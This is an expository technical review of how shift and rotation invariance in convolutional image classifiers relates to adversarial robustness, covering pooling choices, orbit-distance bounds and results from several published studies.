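Singla and colleagues prove a general version for any two sets of images. A linear classifier's average score over all shifts of an image equals its score on a uniform image with the same mean brightness. At least one shift scores at or above this average and at least one scores at or below it, so a classifier that is right for every shift must also separate the uniform images. The widest possible gap between the classes is √d times the difference in mean brightness. For the dots, the means are 1/d and −1/d, so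 the gap is 2/√d and the radius is 1/√d. If the two classes overlap in mean brightness, no linear classifier can get every shift right.

An attacker can fool the best linear classifier by lowering every pixel by 1/d, which changes the mean as much as the dot does. With 784 pixels and 255 brightness steps from black to white, each pixel changes by about a sixth of a step, too little for an ordinary image file to record.

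A fully connected classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel and get a radius of 1, but it then gives a dot anywhere else a score of 0. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) compare margins on all transformed copies of the training images. They prove that, if an invariant linear classifier can separate the classes, a linear network with built-in invariance ends training with at least as large a margin on those copies as a fully connected linear network trained on the same original images. The proof assumes that the transformations preserve lengths, as shifts do, and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Across all dot positions, the smallest distance to the boundary is 1/√d for the invariant network and 0 for the fully connected one.

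They also prove that a fully connected linear network trained on every transformed copy learns the same classifier as the invariant network. The radius of 1/√d therefore comes from requiring a linear classifier to recognize the dot at every position, whether that requirement is built into the architecture or learned from the training data.

### Wide networks with global average pooling

The networks in the experiment contained ReLUs, so their architecture didn't force them to be linear. Singla and colleagues analyzed them using the neural tangent kernel. As a network's width approaches infinity, training it becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which scores a new image by its similarity to each training image. The kernel measures this similarity and depends only on the architecture and how the weights are initialized.

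Consider a two-layer fully connected network without biases, the constants that a network can add before a ReLU. Its kernel for two images z and x at an angle φ is

k(z, x) = [2(z·x)(π − φ) + ‖z‖‖x‖ sin φ] / π.

If x is the image with the white dot, the image with the black dot is −x, and its angle to z is π − φ. The sine terms are then equal and cancel when we subtract the two similarities:

k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z·x.

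The trained network is therefore a linear classifier whose weights form a picture of the dot, and its radius is 1.

The convolutional version has one convolutional layer followed by global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Its kernel averages k over all pairs of patches, one from each image. The difference for each pair is again twice the product of the patches. In the sum over all pairs, every pixel of z is multiplied by every pixel of x equally often, so the result depends only on the total brightness of each image. This network is also linear, but it classifies images by their mean brightness and has a radius of 1/√d.

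The theorem assumes infinite width, but a short argument gives the same limit for any width. Let z be the white-dot image with every pixel lowered by 1/d, so that its pixels add up to 0. For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The difference between a filter's average-pooled responses to z and to −z is therefore the average of its responses to z before the ReLU, which is 0 because the pixels of z add up to 0. So the network gives z and −z the same score, whatever its filters and output weights. But z is 1/√d away from the white-dot image and −z is the same distance from the black-dot image, so the network can't classify both correctly.

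The argument depends on average pooling, a single convolutional layer and having no biases before the ReLU. A different kind of pooling shows that invariance alone isn't enough for it to hold.

### Maximum pooling on the dots

The classifier uses two filters that each cover one pixel, with weights +1 and −1, each followed by a ReLU. The first filter responds only to pixels brighter than gray, and the second only to darker ones. The classifier pools each filter's responses over the whole image, subtracts the second pooled response from the first, and classifies the dot as white if the result is positive.

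With average pooling, the result is the mean pixel value, so the radius is 1/√d. With maximum pooling, the result is the brightest pixel's distance above gray minus the darkest pixel's distance below gray, which is 1 for the white dot. To change the answer, an attacker must make some pixel at least as dark as the brightest one is bright. Lowering the dot to a and another pixel to −a takes a perturbation of length √((1 − a)² + a²), which is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Changing more pixels only adds length, and turning the dot itself dark takes a perturbation of length at least 1.

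| Classifier | Right at every position? | Radius, 28 × 28 pixels | Radius, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on the dot's pixel | No | 1 | 1 |
| Average pooling | Yes | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
| Maximum pooling | Yes | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The two pooled classifiers have the same filters and are both completely invariant to shifts, but their radii differ by a factor of about 20 for the smaller image. Average pooling divides the dot's contribution by the number of pixels but does not reduce the effect of slightly darkening the whole image.

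Even average pooling can avoid the problem if the network has biases. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, point out that the largest of several numbers is at most ξ exactly when the sum of ReLU(number − ξ) is zero, so a sum with a threshold can make the same decision as a maximum. Subtracting 1/2 from each response before the ReLU makes the average-pooled classifier ignore faint changes. A perturbation shorter than 1/2 leaves the dot above 1/2 and can't bring any other pixel below −1/2, so the radius is at least 1/2 for an image of any size.

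Training may not find such a solution. The convolutional network that Singla and colleagues trained on the dots didn't meet the assumptions of their theorem, but its radius was still close to 1/√d.

### The price of invariance

No invariant classifier can be more robust on the dots than the one with maximum pooling. A white dot and a black dot are 2 apart in the same place but only √2 apart in different places, so no classifier can guarantee a correct answer at every position when the perturbation is larger than half of √2, about 0.707. The same limit, half the smallest distance between the two classes, applies to any group of transformations that preserve distances.

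Let x and y be images from different classes, and let D be the distance between their orbits. Let y′ be the transformed copy of y closest to x, at distance D. The midpoint between x and y′ is D/2 from both. The class that the classifier assigns to the midpoint must be wrong for x or for y′, so one of them has a radius of at most D/2. An invariant classifier has the same radius at y as at y′, because transforming a perturbation together with the image doesn't change the perturbation's length.

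A classifier that assigns every image to the class of the nearest orbit reaches this limit. It is invariant, since transforming an image doesn't change its distance to any orbit. Let D be the smallest distance between orbits of different classes. After a perturbation shorter than D/2, x is still less than D/2 from its own orbit and, by the triangle inequality, more than D/2 from every orbit of another class, so its assigned class stays the same. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives the corresponding result without transformations. If classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is accurate and has a radius of at least r on all of them. The limit applies only to images that belong to the classes. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a constant classifier has a guaranteed radius everywhere.

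Invariance therefore lowers the best radius from half the distance between the images to half the distance between their orbits. For the dots, the radius falls from 1 to 0.707, a loss of 29%, whereas average pooling without biases loses 96%.

Even the 29% is due to the task. The midpoint argument depends only on the classifier labeling y′ correctly, so any classifier that must recognize dots everywhere faces the same limit, whether or not it is invariant. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) measures a perturbation as the smallest distance over all transformed copies, so that a shift counts as no change. By this measure, an exactly invariant classifier keeps its radius, whereas the fully connected classifier with all its weight on one pixel has a radius of 0, because moving the dot makes its score 0.

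Maximum pooling reaches the limit because it computes distances between orbits. According to *Group-invariant max filtering*, the squared distance between the orbits of images z and a is

‖z‖² + ‖a‖² − 2M,

where M is the largest product of z with any shifted copy of a, which is the number that maximum pooling gives if a is the filter. The white-dot and black-dot images have the same length, so the nearest orbit is the one with the larger maximum. The same design gives the best possible radius for any two images if the filters are as large as the images and a constant corrects for any difference in length.

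A real class contains too many images for a network to have one filter for each, so the network has to rely on a limited set of features. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) measures how evenly such features preserve the distances between orbits, using α and β for the smallest and largest ratios of feature distance to orbit distance. If orbits of different classes are at least D apart, their features are at least αD apart, while a perturbation δ moves the features by at most β‖δ‖. A readout that picks the class with the nearest features therefore has a radius of at least (α/β) · D/2, which is smaller than the best invariant classifier's radius by at most a factor of β/α.

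For the single-layer network with average pooling and no biases, α is 0, because z and −z can lie on different orbits and still have the same features. The lower bound Tsoukanis proved assumes that the features separate all orbits, so it doesn't apply to this network.

### Average and maximum pooling in trained networks

Most comparisons in trained networks favor average pooling. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) offers a theoretical reason: averaging k responses divides the variance of independent Gaussian noise by k, while the maximum of noisy responses is too high on average. The paper also proves that maximum pooling is more sensitive than average pooling in the worst case.

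Averaging over 784 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by 28, but it divides the contribution of a single dot by 784. If each pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average-pooled classifier is right only about 64% of the time, while the maximum-pooled one is almost always right. Averaging would work better for a pattern that fills the image, since the pattern's contribution wouldn't shrink.

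Natural images may be closer to that case. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found average pooling more robust than maximum pooling on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a network with maximum pooling, a PGD attack changed which position held the maximum in 40.9% of the windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) also recommends average pooling after tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where maximum pooling did worse as the feature maps grew. However, in a short, preliminary experiment by Matoba and colleagues, networks with maximum pooling were more robust than networks that approximated it with ReLUs.

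*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that average pooling gives smaller gradients than strides do. Smaller gradients improve robustness only if the score gap doesn't shrink just as much, and on the dots it does shrink. A decline in robustness with image size is not necessarily a sign of invariance, because the paper also proves that, with random initial weights and a fixed change per pixel, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of pixels in both fully connected and convolutional networks. Trained convolutional networks showed the same growth on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

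### Varying the invariance on MNIST

Singla and colleagues also tested networks on real images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Fully connected networks and shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust to PGD attacks, especially those with large perturbations. The attacks took only 10 steps from a single starting point, so both kinds of network are probably less robust than measured.

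To vary the invariance gradually, they trained a series of networks on MNIST with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the images. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Circular padding extends the image with pixels from the opposite edge, so each filter fits in more positions. They measured invariance by consistency, which is how often a network gives an image the same label after a random shift. The number of positions in the table follows from the filter and padding sizes.

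| Padding (pixels) | Positions per filter | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.1% |
| 4 | 25 | 18.1% |
| 8 | 81 | 15.1% |
| 12 | 169 | 21.7% |
| 16 | 289 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 441 | 38.4% |
| 24 | 625 | 71.5% |
| 28 | 841 | 97.8% |

The more consistent networks were less robust, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated architectures, because the number and size of the filters stay the same. But the networks use global average pooling, so more padding also means averaging over more positions, and averaging caused most of the loss of robustness on the dots. Repeating the series with maximum pooling would help separate the effect of consistency from that of averaging. Comparing the networks with padding of 0, 4 and 8 could also help, since their consistency is about the same but they average over 1, 25 and 81 positions.

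Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, varied the padding in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training and filters of 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy under a weak version of AutoAttack was 8.5% with zeros around the image and 4.7% with circular padding, which makes convolution exactly equivariant to shifts that wrap around. This is weak support for Singla and colleagues, because repeating the pixels at the edge, which doesn't have that property, gave almost the same accuracy as circular padding (4.9%). Gavrikov and Keuper didn't measure consistency, and they cite earlier work in which zero padding increased invariance to shifts. Filter size mattered much more than padding. With zero padding, enlarging the filters to 9 by 9 pixels raised robust accuracy from 8.5% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell by only two points.

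### AlexNet and vision transformers

On ImageNet, Singla and colleagues compared AlexNet with newer convolutional networks. AlexNet had the lowest consistency, 78.1% compared with more than 85% for the others, and was clearly the most robust. It was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalization, a rescaling of each layer's responses that some researchers blame for fragility. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network had consistencies of 34.8% and 29.2%, compared with more than 75% for the ResNets. Both had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

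These networks differ in much more than invariance. AlexNet is shallower, and its first filters are 11 by 11 pixels, compared with 3 by 3 in VGG. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest that filter size alone can have a large effect. Networks with lower clean accuracy can also have simpler decision rules that change less from pixel to pixel.

The comparison with vision transformers has similar problems. Singla and colleagues found two transformers more robust but less consistent than two ResNets pretrained on the same large dataset. The transformers' consistencies were 83.5% and 78.1%, and the ResNets' were 87.2% and 88.3%. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) also found transformers more robust in most tests. But under the smallest perturbations, PGD fooled a large transformer trained only on ImageNet 44.9% of the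 time and a ResNet-50 35.8% of the time. Benz, Ham and colleagues warn that it is nearly impossible to rule out all other factors with publicly available models.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, controlled for several of those factors. They compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and nearly identical clean accuracy. After ordinary training, the transformer had 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8% under AutoAttack with a maximum change of 0.001, and both fell to zero at 4/255. After adversarial training, the transformer had 35.5% accuracy at 4/255 and the ResNet 26.4%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that transformers use, raised its accuracy to 35.5% too. The ResNet kept its convolutions and pooling, so the gap after adversarial training wasn't due to shift invariance.

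### When shifts add dimensions to the data

Singla and colleagues suspected that invariance does harm when the shifted copies of the training data fill many more dimensions than the data itself. They tested this on two sets of artificial signals, each signal 2,000 values long. The first set contained random vectors at right angles to one another, n in each class. The shifted copies of even one vector fill all 2,000 dimensions. The second set contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifts add no dimensions.

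The table gives the average length of the perturbation that changed the answer.

| Signals | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The invariant network was less robust on the random vectors and more robust on the waves, so the same kind of invariance can accompany either lower or higher robustness, depending on the data. The waves all have a mean of zero, so no linear shift-invariant classifier could separate them. The convolutional network, which had the larger radius on the waves, must therefore have used its nonlinearity.

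The orbit distance suggests that little of the loss on the random vectors was unavoidable. Suppose the vectors have length 1. Two of them at right angles are √2 apart, so the best radius without invariance is half that, 0.707. Random vectors remain nearly at right angles when shifted. With n = 50, there are about 5 million ways to pair a vector from one class with a shifted vector from the other, and even the closest pair should be about 1.33 apart. The best invariant radius is therefore about 0.67, twenty times the 0.033 that the convolutional network achieved.

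The fully connected network's radius was also much smaller than it could have been. The best linear classifier for 2n such vectors has a radius of 1/√(2n), which is 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050 for the three values of n. The network's radii of 0.113, 0.083 and 0.060 are only slightly larger, so it seems to have learned a nearly linear rule. Both networks were limited mainly by the rules they learned in training.

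Singla and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of dimension from that of margin. They gave all the vectors in a class a shared component of size p, which guarantees a linear margin of at least √2·p however many dimensions the data fill. They trained only fully connected networks on these data, because they couldn't control the margin for the shifted copies. As n rose from 50 to 200, the radius fell from 0.106 to 0.060 with p = 0, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with p = 0.3. They tentatively concluded that extra dimensions reduce robustness only when they also reduce the margin.

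Benz and colleagues built another two-image task, with a dark stripe on a gray background that is vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. The shortest perturbations they found had lengths of 12.6 for a convolutional network, 25.1 for a fully connected one and 27.8 for a vision transformer. The perturbation for the convolutional network had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the center. Benz and colleagues see a possible link to shift invariance but call it vague.

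If the stripes have the same size and shade, invariance need not reduce robustness in this task. The stripes overlap most when both are centered, so shifting them can't bring the two images closer together. The best invariant classifier would therefore be just as robust as the best classifier without invariance, but the trained convolutional network was only half as robust as the fully connected one.

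## Networks built or trained to handle rotation

Convolution doesn't make a network equivariant to rotations, but the network can learn to tolerate them from rotated training images, or its designers can design its layers to handle rotation. Researchers have tried both approaches and tested whether small pixel perturbations then fool the network more easily, with nearly opposite results for the two.

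### How rotations and shifts fool ordinary networks

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) fooled ordinary classifiers using only rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10). They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the image as misclassified if any combination caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

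This search worked much better than following the gradient. The loss rises and falls repeatedly as the angle changes, so a gradient attack tends to stop at a minor peak. Gradients work well for pixel attacks, where an exhaustive search through thousands of dimensions would be impossible.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images mostly solved the problem on MNIST but helped only slightly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues did better by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and taking a vote over several transformed copies at test time. With these methods, their best ImageNet model kept 56% accuracy under the search, compared with 34% for ordinary training on transformed images.

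Training networks to resist pixel perturbations did not make them resist rotations, and Engstrom and colleagues described the two kinds of robustness as largely orthogonal. If the two were fully independent, a network could become more invariant to rotation without becoming weaker against pixel attacks.

### Training with larger and larger rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found that networks become less resistant to adversarial attack as they are trained on larger rotations. They trained the same architecture several times, widening the range of random rotations from none to ±180°, and measured how often each network's label stayed the same when the image was rotated and how often it withstood a PGD attack. They tested architectures including VGG16 and ResNet-18 on datasets including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100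 categories).

They also tested group-equivariant networks, which apply every filter in four orientations, 90° apart. Rotating the image by 90° then moves and reorders the responses without changing their values.

In both kinds of network, wider rotations in training made the labels more stable under rotation and less stable under PGD. Random shifts in training had a similar effect. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network under PGD with a limit of 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotations to 20% with the full range. Its average distance from the decision boundary fell from about 5 to less than 4. (An ordinary network rarely keeps 65% at that size, but Kamath and colleagues normalized their images, so the scale may not be the usual 0 to 1.)

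The MNIST result is partly due to the fact that a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The orbits of the two digits nearly touch, so no classifier that must recognize both at every angle can have a large robust radius on them. CIFAR-10 is a fairer test because it has no such pair of classes. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, on images rotated by a random angle within ±180°, and under PGD at 8/255.

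| Training | Clean | Rotated | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Both together, in increasing steps | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

Without adversarial training, PGD at 8/255 reduces accuracy to almost zero with or without rotations, so their effect is visible only at smaller perturbation sizes such as 2/255. With adversarial training, adding rotations lowers robust accuracy from 44.9% to 32.8%. But clean accuracy also falls, from 80.1% to 54.6%, which by itself lowers robust accuracy. Among the images each network classifies correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly afterward is about 56% without rotations and about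 60% with them.

By the same calculation, however, the share falls from 59% to 48% for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. These results therefore don't settle whether rotations make correctly classified images easier to attack or mainly make the network worse at its task.

The networks in the last two rows have the same architecture and end up training on the same range of rotations and the same attack size, but the one that reached them in steps does better on all three measures. Some of the loss from combining the two goals therefore came from the difficulty of the training, not from a conflict between them.

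When networks were trained for rotation and for adversarial robustness one after the other, only the second training had much effect. Rotation training after adversarial training reduced robust accuracy to zero. Retraining on upright images might have done the same, but Kamath and colleagues do not report that comparison.

They also report a reverse effect. As they raised the perturbation limit in adversarial training, the networks' labels became less stable under rotations and shifts. Accuracy over the full range of rotations fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%, even though clean accuracy fell by almost 13 points.

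The reverse effect also depends on the kind of movement. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) strengthened adversarial training by increasing the number of PGD steps. Robustness to rotations and shifts of the whole image tended to fall, but robustness to attacks that displace pixels locally rose steadily. They counted only images that each network classified correctly before the attack, which reduces the influence of clean accuracy.

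### When one feature can't resist both attacks

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes data for which a trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is 1 or −1. One pixel, x₀, has mean y and standard deviation 1/α, where α is a constant. Each of the other d pixels has a mean of only ηy, where η = α/√d, and standard deviation 1.

With α = 2 and a million pixels, η = 0.002. A single weak pixel is nearly useless, but the sum of all of them has a mean of 2,000y and a standard deviation of 1,000, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time, as does the sign of x₀ alone.

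An attacker who can change every pixel by 2η, or 0.004, can reverse the means of all the weak pixels, so that their sum indicates the wrong class. The same change hardly affects x₀. A classifier that resists pixel perturbations must therefore rely on x₀.

Rotations and shifts have the opposite effect. The weak pixels all have the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing, but a shift can move x₀. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, x₀ can land in any of 49 places. A classifier that ignores all 49 and adds up the remaining pixels is robust to shifts but vulnerable to the pixel attack. If it relies on x₀ in its usual place instead, it resists the pixel attack but fails when x₀ moves.

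The sum of all 49 pixels includes x₀ wherever it lands, but the other 48 pixels add noise with a standard deviation of about 7, compared with a signal of about 1, so classifying by the sum is right only about 56% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do much better. If x₀ can move to N places, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 1/2, the error rate of guessing, minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

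The proof requires noise that can hide x₀. Maximum pooling could find the dot anywhere on the blank background of the dot images, but in this data the most extreme of the 49 values is usually noise. The data also put all the evidence that resists pixel attacks into a single pixel. A real object, by contrast, has many parts that move together, and a classifier can recognize them by their arrangement.

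Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of attack at once usually added 5–10% error compared with training against each one separately. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that a network trained against both pixel and spatial attacks was less robust than specialized networks in most settings.

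Kamath and colleagues use similar data for their own theorem, but their rotations leave x₀ in place, like the pixel at the center of an image, and rearrange the weak pixels. The weak pixels have positive or negative means according to a fixed code, so a rotation scrambles the pattern that identifies the class. If x₀ equals the label with probability p, then

accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − [(1 − p)/p] × accuracy on rotated inputs.

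When p is close to 1/2, the two accuracies can't add up to much more than 1, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that they can't both be high. But a classifier that reads only x₀ is right with probability p whether the input is rotated, attacked or unaltered, so with p = 0.95 it is 95% accurate in all three cases. The conflict is severe only when x₀ barely predicts the label, and then no classifier can do much better than guess under attack, even if it never has to recognize a rotated input. The bound also holds for accuracy on unrotated inputs, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't specific to rotation.

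### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues report that building rotation into the layers makes a network more robust. Their baseline is a plain convolutional network with 4 or 10 layers. Their parallel design replaces the first layer with separate branches and joins their outputs. One branch has ordinary filters, another applies its filters in four orientations, and an optional third applies the same filters to copies of the image at several sizes. The later layers are ordinary.

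These networks were trained without adversarial examples and then attacked with FGSM and PGD. The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel was mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 (about 3 to 10 brightness steps). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD.

| Branches in the first layer | 0.01 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.5% | Below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale | 21.3% | 1.4% |
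| Ordinary and rotation | 24.7% | 3.8% |
| All three | 29.6% | 6.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a 10-layer network in which every convolution is rotation-equivariant was 65.0% accurate under PGD attacks of size 0.01 and 52.4% accurate at 0.03 (close to the common limit of 8/255). An ordinary network with adversarial training scored 67.0% and 54.0%. The gap was wider at 0.05, where the equivariant network scored 37.8% and the ordinary one 42.1%.

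These scores are high for a network trained without adversarial examples. Kamath and colleagues' ordinary VGG16 scored only 0.05% at 8/255. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) compared a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a rotation-equivariant version that had the same number of weights. Equivariance lowered the success rate of rotation attacks from 77.9% to 52.1%. But FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, almost always fooled the paper's networks.

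The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Dumont and colleagues don't give the sizes of their pixel perturbations. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, so its success rate is not very informative without the size of the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients, so misleading gradients may have inflated their scores. They also didn't test adversarial rotations, so their results don't show how much invariance the new layers added.

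Their results on CIFAR-10C are another reason for caution. It contains CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in 19 ways, such as by blur, noise and fog. The table gives accuracy when these images are also adversarially perturbed, averaged over all 19 corruptions.

| Network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| With a rotation branch | 13.6% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| With rotation and scale branches | 3.0% | 0.05% | 0.0% |

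The network with both branches was the most robust of the parallel designs on clean images, but it does worse than the baseline on corrupted ones. Even on images with altered brightness, the corruption that the baseline handles best, it scores 8.4% at 0.01, compared with 14.8% for the baseline.

### Equal gradients can still be large

Wang and colleagues support their results with a theorem about the gap between the scores of two classes. If the network is equivariant, the transformations preserve distances, and the scores meet a further condition on how they transform, then the gradient of this gap has the same length at every point on an orbit. The guaranteed radius, which is the gap divided by the largest gradient nearby, is then the same for an image of an upright cat and a rotated copy of it.

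Equal gradients can all be large, so the conclusion that equivariant networks have tighter guarantees doesn't follow. For example, the average-pooling classifier for the dots is exactly invariant to shifts and has the same gradient everywhere, but its robust radius is only 0.036 at every position.

A second theorem shows that the gradient varies much less along the orbit than off it. This offers almost no protection here, because the four orientations of an image are separate points, so every small perturbation moves off the orbit. Even if the orbit included rotations by any angle, it would be only a curve, and nearly all small perturbations would still move off it.

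A better argument for equivariance is that averaging can shorten gradients. Suppose we average a classifier's score gap over four orientations of the input. If the four gradients with respect to the original image each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 1/2. If the gap is also the same in all four orientations, averaging leaves it unchanged, and the robust radius roughly doubles.

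But if the classifier recognizes only the upright image and has a gap of zero in the other three orientations, averaging divides the gap by four and the gradient by two, which halves the radius. Averaging can therefore help or harm, depending on what the classifier has learned about rotated images.

### Equivariance, augmentation and final pooling

The results of these studies differ partly because some change the network's architecture and others change its training data. An equivariant layer keeps the orientation of each feature. A network built from such layers becomes invariant when it pools over orientations and positions, and this pooling can give different images the same representation. Augmentation, or training on transformed images, pushes the network to give every rotated copy of an image the same label, and training can change all the filters.

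In Wang and colleagues' parallel networks, ordinary layers follow the equivariant branch, and nothing forces the output to be invariant to rotation. Their gains therefore won't show that invariance is harmless, even if they withstand stronger attacks. The losses that Kamath and colleagues found don't show that equivariant layers do harm either, because they grew as the training images changed while the layers stayed the same.

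*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately inside networks by comparing a layer's responses to an image with its responses to a transformed copy. The method finds the weighted combinations of positions in the two sets of responses that correlate most strongly. The equivariance score is the average correlation, which is close to 1 if a linear rule can recover one set from the other. A high invariance score also requires the matching combinations to use the same weights, so that the features stay in place.

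In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance started at about 0.11 and rose. Augmentation increased both scores in the deepest layer, equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. The network therefore gained invariance without losing more information about position and orientation. But the transformations were mild: rotations of at most 15°, shifts of up to 5% and size changes of up to 10%.

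In another experiment, a network trained only to classify scored lower on both measures than one that also learned to outline objects. Lin and colleagues attribute this to global average pooling, which removes the penalty for features that end up in the wrong place. Besides discarding information itself, the final pooling can thus affect what the earlier layers learn to keep.

If the augmentation result also holds for large rotations, the fragility that Kamath and colleagues observed is unlikely to come from information lost in the convolutional layers. But the classes could still have moved closer together. Lin and colleagues ran no attacks, and a correlation stays the same when a layer shrinks a difference a hundredfold, unless the difference becomes so small that their method filters it out. A layer can therefore have a high equivariance score even if a tiny change in its responses is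 enough to turn one class into another.

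## Pooling with subsampling does not deliver shift invariance

The trade-off between selectivity and invariance can explain fragility only in networks that are invariant. The convolutional networks that Singla and colleagues trained on the dots are exactly invariant to shifts, because they average over every position in the image. Most networks used in practice skip positions as they pool, which makes them much less invariant than their design suggests.

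Zhang (2019) gives a short example in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. The signal is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and maximum pooling uses windows of two values with a stride of 2. The windows contain (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one place, with the value that leaves one end reappearing at the other, every window contains a 0 and a 1, and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Averaging the outputs doesn't restore invariance, because the average rises from 1/2 to 1.

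### What the stride does

Maximum pooling with a stride of 2 amounts to two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and is equivariant to shifts. The second keeps every other value, which breaks the equivariance because the result is either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where it starts.

According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. With a stride of 2, every wave in the map of responses must therefore have a cycle longer than four positions. A wave that alternates between high and low at each position has a cycle of only two, so every second sample is always a high or always a low. This distortion, called aliasing, makes the wave look like a constant, whose value changes when the wave shifts by one position.

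In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove that if a response map satisfies the sampling theorem, the sum of its sampled values is the same for every shift. A network that ends in global average pooling would then be invariant despite its strides. If the map does not satisfy the theorem, exact invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the product of the strides. In InceptionResNetV2, a deep image classifier, that product is about 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only about one in 3,600 shifts.

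### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 images by one pixel and counted how often the top label from published ImageNet classifiers changed. In one test they cropped a random square from each photograph and shifted the crop by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and shifted it by one pixel within that background. The ranges in the table cover two published versions of the same network.

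| Network | Label changes, moved square | Label changes, small image on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5–6% | 11–18% |
| ResNet-50 | 6–14% | 20–29% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss chose the shift in advance and did not search for a harmful one, so these are not attacks. People can hardly see the difference between the two images.

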